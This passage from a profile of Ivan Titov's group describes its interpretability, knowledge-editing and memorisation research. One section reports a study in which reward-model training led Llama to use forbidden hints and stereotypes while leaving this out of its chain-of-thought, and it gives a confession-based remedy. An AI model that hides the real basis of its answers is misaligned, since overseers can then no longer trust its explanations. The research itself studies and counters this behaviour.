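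Voita and Titov subtracted the labels' code length under the fully trained probe from the online code length, and interpreted the remainder as the description length of the probe. This was an intuition, since the online code encodes only labels, not the probe's weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a closely related quantity, the prequential regret, is an upper limit on the description length of a trained network. That description length is relative to the networks that the training method tends to produce, so the theorem supports the intuition but doesn't make the remainder an exact measure of complexity.

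Researchers still use the method. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) both include a probe of this kind, but they describe it in nearly identical words, so they probably count as one use.

### Finding the words that a prediction depends on

Researchers can hide part of a network's input to find out which information it uses. In this method, called erasure, they treat a word as irrelevant if the prediction stays the same without it. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) showed how erasure can mislead in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*

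In their simplest example, a network reads a row of digits and decides whether it contains more 8s than 1s. To do this reliably, it has to take every 8 and every 1 into account. But when a row has more 8s than 1s, a search that chooses which digits to hide separately for each row can keep a single 8 and hide everything else without changing the answer. De Cao and colleagues call this "hindsight bias". The search finds a small input that reproduces the answer, but that input may reveal little about how the network handled the full row.

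The same thing happened with real text. For a question about where the Broncos, an American football team, had practised for the Super Bowl, erasure kept essentially just the answer, "Stanford University", and hid even the question.

Their own method, DiffMask, trains a small classifier on many examples. The classifier reads the network's representations up to a chosen layer and predicts which input words are safe to hide. A learned filler vector replaces those words, and the network runs again on the masked input $\hat{x}$. Training tries to hide as many words as possible while keeping the output nearly the same:

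$$\min \sum_x \lVert z(x)\rVert_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad D\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(\hat{x})\big)\le m \ \text{ for every } x$$

The mask $z(x)$ has a zero for each hidden word, so $\lVert z(x)\rVert_0$ counts the words that remain. $D$ measures how far the new output $f(\hat{x})$ is from the original $f(x)$, and $m$ is the largest difference allowed. Since this problem is too hard to solve exactly, training replaces the strict limit with an adjustable penalty for exceeding it.

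Sharing one classifier across examples makes it harder to tailor a mask to a particular answer, because the classifier has to work from what the network has computed by a given layer. In the digit network, it could not hide anything at the lowest layer, where the digits had not yet been combined with the question. One layer up, it correctly kept all the 8s and 1s and hid the rest. When De Cao and colleagues optimised masks separately for each example, the result on the Broncos question again resembled that of erasure.

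For the digit task, they could work out which of the network's internal representations mattered and score each method against that. On a scale where zero is a perfect match, DiffMask scored 0.00 and four other methods scored between 0.18 and 0.27. They then applied DiffMask to BERT. In a model that classified the sentiment of sentences, hiding 46% of the input changed F1 only from 37.9 to 38.3. In a 24-layer question-answering model, the classifier needed 13 to 16 layers before it could discard the Broncos' hotel as a possible answer.

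Nobody knows the correct explanation for BERT's predictions, so De Cao and colleagues used a few examples to compare DiffMask with other methods on that model. They deliberately didn't grade the masks against words that people had marked as important, because agreement with people would show that an explanation was plausible, and they wanted faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model actually reached its output. DiffMask also shares a weakness with ordinary probes, because its classifier could learn for itself that some words, such as "the", are usually safe to hide, even if the network makes no such distinction.

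*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2021) used the same idea to hide links in a graph instead of words. One network it analysed was the role labeller that Marcheggiani and Titov built on dependency trees in 2017, and the masks showed which types of link the labeller relied on. This is the most direct connection between BroadSem's work on parsing and its work on interpretability.

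Titov's parsing and interpretability work are also connected in their methods. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) built a classifier in which one part makes a yes-or-no choice about each word of a text, such as a beer review, and the other makes its prediction from the chosen words alone. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), a survey, treats this as a latent-variable problem, because the training data usually doesn't show which words to choose. Caio Corro and Titov faced a similar problem in 2019 when they trained parsers with latent trees. A tree, like a selection of words, consists of all-or-nothing choices, which are awkward for a method that learns by small adjustments.

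Titov's experience with latent variables in parsing probably prepared him for this work, but this is an inference. De Cao and colleagues relate their masks to the 2019 word-selection method, not to parsing. On his homepage, Titov lists binary variables and differentiable masking among his current interests and latent variable models among his earlier ones, without connecting them. The resemblance is still close, since the Geneva parser's latent features were also either on or off. The main difference is that each later variable corresponds to a known head, word or link.

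### Editing a single fact

In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) wanted to correct a language model's answer to a factual question without retraining the model or disturbing its other answers. For example, one model gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and they wanted to change this to "Windhoek". The obvious method is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on the new answer, but this can damage unrelated knowledge.

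They trained a second network, KnowledgeEditor, to predict the necessary change in the first network's weights. It reads the question, the old answer and the desired one. It also receives the gradient, which indicates how each weight should move to make the new answer more likely. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $g$ for the editor, the edited weights are:

$$\theta'=\theta+g(x,y,a)$$

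Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the old answer and $a$ the new one. The editor learns to make $a$ likely while keeping the model's outputs for other inputs almost the same. DiffMask is also trained to meet a goal under a limit on how far the outputs may move. De Cao and colleagues tried limiting the size of the weight change instead, but the model then kept fewer than half of its other predictions, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on the output.

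They tested the editor on a BERT model that judged whether claims were true and on a BART model that answered questions from memory. They measured how often the edit succeeded, how many other predictions survived ("retention"), and how often the new answer also appeared for machine-generated paraphrases of the input ("consistency"):

| Task and method | Success | Retention | Consistency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
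| Fact-checking: fine-tune first layer | 100.0% | 99.4% | 42.2% |
| Fact-checking: fine-tune all layers | 100.0% | 87.0% | 95.6% |
| Fact-checking: editor | 98.8% | 98.1% | 82.7% |
| Fact-checking: editor trained with paraphrases | 98.5% | 98.6% | 95.3% |
| Questions: fine-tune first layer | 98.7% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Questions: fine-tune all layers | 100.0% | 67.6% | 97.8% |
| Questions: editor | 94.7% | 98.7% | 86.5% |
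| Questions: editor trained with paraphrases | 94.1% | 98.6% | 91.2% |

In fact-checking, fine-tuning either failed to change the predictions for most paraphrases or damaged other predictions, while an editor trained with paraphrases avoided both problems. In question answering, the editor was better mainly because it retained other predictions, since fine-tuning the first layer was slightly better at making the edit. Repeating the update when the first attempt failed raised the editor's success rate in question answering to 99.6% but lowered retention by about one point.

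These tests measure control over a model's outputs more than the correction of its knowledge. For fact-checking, De Cao and colleagues reversed the model's verdict whether or not it was correct. For question answering, they replaced the model's answer with one of its lower-ranked alternatives. They also did not test whether an edit carried over to facts that follow from it. A model that has learned that Windhoek is Namibia's capital should also be able to answer which country has Windhoek as its capital, but the tests did not cover such questions because they are not paraphrases of the original.

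The editor made its largest changes in a small part of the model, mostly in weights that determine how attention is distributed. De Cao and colleagues suggested that the editor could therefore be used to probe how models store facts, but left this for later. Titov's group has since returned to the question in its work on memorisation.

Other researchers soon took up the editing problem. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) reported that KnowledgeEditor did poorly at editing a model's continuations of Wikipedia text. It suggested this was because the editor saves computation by building the scaling and offset for each large weight matrix from just two vectors, which restricts the changes it can make. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) identified a range of layers involved in recalling facts and then changed the weights there, instead of training a second network to predict edits.

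## What has his group worked on since 2022?

Since 2022 Titov's group has mostly studied large language models, including whether the models' explanations are true and where they store what they memorise. The group's largest grant is a Vici, which comes from the same Dutch scheme as his earlier Vidi but is for more senior researchers. According to ILLC, the project is called "Language-Driven Modularity in Neural Networks", has a budget of 1.5 million euros, and runs from December 2022 to August 2028.

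### The Vici project

The University of Amsterdam (2022) called the project "Making neural networks think through language" when it announced the grant. To build an AI system, developers had to define one task and collect a lot of data for it, and the system then failed on even slightly different tasks. Titov wanted networks to think through language so that, like people, they would find solutions that carry over to new tasks.

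General-purpose language models soon overtook part of this problem. ChatGPT came out two weeks before the project began, and models of its kind can attempt a wide range of tasks without separate training for each. Titov's job advertisements suggest that his plans changed too. In 2024 the University of Amsterdam sought postdocs to work on modular learning, on using language to aid decisions, and on agents that learn to communicate with each other while staying transparent to humans. By December 2025, the ILLC advertisement *Postdoctoral Researcher in Large Language Models* listed continual learning (learning new things without forgetting old ones), reasoning, safety and collaboration between agents.

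The project's four current postdocs are J. Jukić, Z.W. Lim, H. Mohebbi and Dennis Ulmer. Rochelle Choenni was also a postdoc on the project until October 2026, and the PhD students J.J. Lin and John Gkountouras left in 2025.

The group's clearest result on modularity concerns mixture-of-experts models. These contain many blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each word to only a few of them. To keep the router from overusing some experts, developers add a penalty during training:

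$$L_{\text{balance}}=N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is how often the router picks expert $i$, and $p_i$ is the average score it gives that expert. The penalty pushes the router to use all experts equally. Training software usually computed the penalty over a handful of texts at a time, so the router had to spread even a single piece of code across all the experts, and none could specialise in code. In 2025 Zihan Qiu, Zeyu Huang, Titov and colleagues computed it over a much larger and more varied batch. The experts then specialised more by subject and the models performed better, in tests on models with up to 42.8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Alibaba's Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models use the method.

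Gkountouras worked on agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions. His paper with Titov and three others, *Language Agents Meet Causality*, appeared at ICLR in 2025. *Causal MAS*, a 2025 survey, describes the paper's approach as having agents learn causal models of their environment. Such a model predicts what an action would change.

In September 2026, Titov announced that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had chosen another of his papers with Gkountouras for an oral presentation. He said about 1% of accepted papers receive one. Judging by its subject, the paper is almost certainly *Clarification as Supervision* (2025), in which one model describes an image and another reasons from the description. The describing model receives less reward when the reasoning model requests clarification, so training favours descriptions that already include the details needed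 for the reasoning.

### Explanations that hide the real reason

Language models now often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People use this text to judge whether to trust the answer, but it can leave out what determined the answer. In *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025), which appeared at ICLR in 2026, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov found that a common kind of training can make this worse.

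The paper came out of a collaboration with Booking.com. Wilker Aziz and Titov lead the Booking.com Lab B.Rain, which has 354,308 euros in funding for April 2021 to August 2027, according to ILLC. Pedro Ferreira was the lab's PhD student until the end of 2025. The paper credits the Mercury Machine Learning Lab, which the University of Amsterdam, TU Delft and Booking.com run together. B.Rain is probably ILLC's part of it.

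The training relies on a reward model, a network that scores responses as a human judge might. Its only inputs are the prompt and the response. Suppose the prompt contains a useful hint and an instruction not to use it. A response that acknowledges using the hint gets a lower score for breaking the instruction, while one that uses the hint without mentioning it gets full credit for a correct answer.

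Ferreira and colleagues built two tests around such hints. In one, they gave the model multiple-choice algebra problems and a "math book" that included the solutions, but instructed it not to use them. In the other, they asked it to choose a male or female pronoun to fill a gap in a sentence about, for example, a toolmaker, and instructed it not to rely on stereotypes about occupations. To measure how much the model relied on the hint, they asked again after replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the occupation with a neutral word such as "person".

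Meta's 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 already used the hints before any extra training. It got 74.8% of the algebra problems right with the solution in the prompt and 56.7% without it, but mentioned the solutions in only 1.6% of its responses.

The simplest way to apply a reward model is to sample 16 responses and keep the one with the highest score. With a 27-billion-parameter reward model, this raised accuracy in algebra from 75.2% to 93.6% and lowered admissions from 2.7% to 1.7%. Much of the accuracy gain was legitimate, though, because accuracy without the solution also rose, from 56.4% to 78.6%. The pronoun test is better evidence, because stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4% when the model had access to the occupation, but only from 49.1% to 51.5% when it did not. Admissions also rose, but by less than half as much as stereotyped answers.

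Ferreira and colleagues' remedy is to give the reward model the information that the explanation leaves out. They ran each question again without the hint to see whether the answer changed. In a "broad" version, whenever it did, they added an acknowledgment to the original response before the reward model scored it, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." A "targeted" version added this only when the answer was correct (or stereotyped) with the hint but not without it.

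When they again picked the best of 16 responses, the targeted version removed 41% of the advantage that the solution gave in algebra and 71% of the extra stereotyping, while the broad version removed 9% and 32%. Adding a confession to every response had little effect, so the improvement came from knowing which responses had relied on the hint.

They also trained the model itself, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). The model wrote ten responses to each question, the reward model ranked them, and training pushed the model towards the best and away from the worst. Ferreira and colleagues counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when the hint was there and didn't mention the hint. These are the percentages of unfaithful explanations with two different reward models:

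| Training | Algebra, 27B reward model | Algebra, 8B reward model | Pronouns, 27B reward model | Pronouns, 8B reward model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 24.8 | 24.8 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 27.2 | 25.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 |
| DPO, broad confessions | 28.3 | 24.5 | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| DPO, targeted confessions | 23.6 | 22.8 | 12.3 | 7.4 |

Ordinary training clearly did harm only for pronouns with the larger reward model. The confessions helped a lot with pronouns but little in algebra, where the test had 254 questions, so a difference of one point is two or three answers. The algebra model also did not disclose its use of the solutions more often. With the larger reward model, it mentioned them in 4.3% of responses after ordinary training and 2.9% after training with targeted confessions. Its score improved because it relied on the solutions less. The score also uses the same rerun test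 that triggers the confessions, so it may overstate how well the method works.

Asking again without the hint is a form of erasure, the method that De Cao, Titov and colleagues criticised in 2020. It is safer here because the researchers chose in advance what to remove and didn't search for whatever they could hide without changing the answer. But this requires someone to know which hint to look for and be able to remove it cleanly, which is the main unsolved problem. The targeted version also requires knowing the correct or stereotyped answer. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that other language models could find and rewrite the hints automatically, but they have not tested this.

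### Where memorisation takes place

The fact editor that De Cao, Aziz and Titov built in 2021 mostly changed the bottom layer of a six-layer model. This was surprising because research on image recognition suggested that lower layers learn general features and deeper layers memorise exceptions. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), Titov and his Edinburgh PhD student Verna Dankers tested whether that holds for language.

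They took four language models with 12 layers each and trained them on 12 classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech. In each task they gave 15% of the training examples a wrong label. A model can't work out a random wrong label from the text, so it has to memorise it. They then used four methods to find the layers responsible:

- **Swapping:** they replaced some layers with those of a twin model trained on the correct labels, and checked whether the model still gave the wrong ones.
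- **Retraining:** they reset some layers and trained them again on correctly labelled examples only.
- **Gradients:** they calculated which layers would have to change most for the model to forget the wrong labels.
- **Probing:** they trained a classifier on each layer's representations to tell mislabelled examples from the rest.

To check the methods, the group first confined memorisation to two known layers. Swapping and retraining found those layers almost every time, but gradients and probing ranked a correct layer first in only just over 60% of cases.

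In the main experiment, memorisation was spread across the network. For most models and tasks, changing any single layer made the model lose fewer than 15% of the wrong labels. In two tasks that they examined closely, they had to change between 7 and 10 of the 12 layers to reverse the memorisation fully. They summarised its depth as a weighted average of the layer numbers:

$$\text{depth}=\sum_{i=1}^{12}\alpha_i\, i$$

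The weight $\alpha_i$ is layer $i$'s share of the total importance. The averages fell near the middle of the network, on the side of the early layers. Replacing the bottom six layers stopped mislabelled examples from moving to the wrong class in every task, while replacing the top six did so in only a few.

The better a model handled new examples of a task, the more its deeper layers took part in memorising, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.75 depending on the measure. So the view from image recognition was partly right, mainly for tasks that a model has learned well.

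For knowledge editing, this means changing a few weights may alter a model's answer without erasing the information behind it. Dankers and Titov thought this might be harmless for facts about cities but was more worrying for personal data. They also suggested it might explain why safety training is easy to undo. Their evidence is limited because random wrong labels may not behave like facts or personal data. Swapping and retraining are also better at ruling layers out than at proving that they matter.

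Later research has not settled the question. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) called the location of memorisation inconclusive. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) found that it depends on the kind of memorisation: lower layers are important for text that a model can partly guess, and the highest layers for text that it has to recall. *Reason to Rote* (2025) also used wrong labels and found distributed memorisation, but the lower layers mattered less in an arithmetic task. The arithmetic result would fit Dankers and Titov's if the model had learned the arithmetic well.

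*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied passages that models can repeat word for word. The influence of these passages on training was spread across the model but peaked in the lower layers. Yet setting a tiny fraction of the parameters to zero stopped the models from repeating the passages. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, changing a single attention head was enough.

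Both results could be true if a small trigger sets off recall while the memory is spread out. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) raises this as a hypothesis. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) similarly proposes that attention heads identify a sequence and other blocks store it. If that is right, disabling the trigger would leave the memory in place, which is the danger Dankers and Titov described.

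ACL, the main scholarly society for NLP, chose Dankers from 34 nominees for its 2026 dissertation award. Her thesis examines how models memorise particular examples, such as idioms, while also learning to build meanings from parts. Titov was on the review committee in 2025 but not in 2026. Ulmer received an honourable mention for a thesis he wrote in Copenhagen under other supervisors.

### Neurons and heads with particular jobs

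The group has also looked for smaller parts of a network. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), including Titov, studied three models that answer questions about images, using questions from 25 cultural groups. Switching off selected neurons, the individual units of a network, hurt the models' answers about one culture much more than their answers about others. The neurons clustered in particular layers, which varied between models.

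Ameen Ali Ali, Lior Wolf and Titov (2026) used a similar approach to improve models. Language models sometimes copy an answer from the examples in a prompt when they should work out the pattern. Removing the neurons that promoted copying improved results across a range of tasks.

Titov has also continued to work on grammar. In 2024 he, Matthias Lindemann and Alexander Koller trained a Transformer to transform dependency trees before training it on its main task. This made it better at semantic parsing of unfamiliar structures. It also produced attention heads that tracked which transformation applied to which word, and the model could reuse these heads later.

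### Current research and statements on safety

Titov groups his current research under five headings on his homepage. "Knowledge in LLMs" covers editing without retraining, unlearning, memorisation and knowledge offloading. "Interpretability and trust" covers differentiable masking, representation analysis, chain-of-thought faithfulness and controllability. The other three are sparsity, post-training methods (including routing, modularity and reasoning) and communication between models.

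His work on unlearning includes a way to trace a model's faults to its training data. Masaru Isonuma and Titov (2024) made a model unlearn one dataset at a time and measured how much its predictions changed. Their method was much more accurate than earlier ones at estimating which datasets led to toxic, biased or untruthful text.

Three PhD students, Abdullah Abdullah, Adam Harrison and Jet Li, joined Titov's group in September 2026. In October he gave invited talks at GroundLM and at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. According to his homepage, Zeyu Huang won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, but Titov does not appear to be an author of that paper. The only NeurIPS 2025 paper listed in ML Anthology's *Titov, Ivan* is a different one, about testing models on long texts, which he wrote with Huang and others.

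Titov has published little about his own views on AI safety. In his CV, he describes his research as making language models "trustworthy, robust, interpretable, and controllable". In a job advertisement, *Postdoc position(s) in generative modeling / Uni Amsterdam* (Titov, 2025), he named AI safety as one of several possible topics, all close to what his group was already exploring. He doesn't discuss the subject more fully on his homepage or in his CV or job advertisements, and he doesn't say there how dangerous he thinks AI might become or how governments should regulate it.
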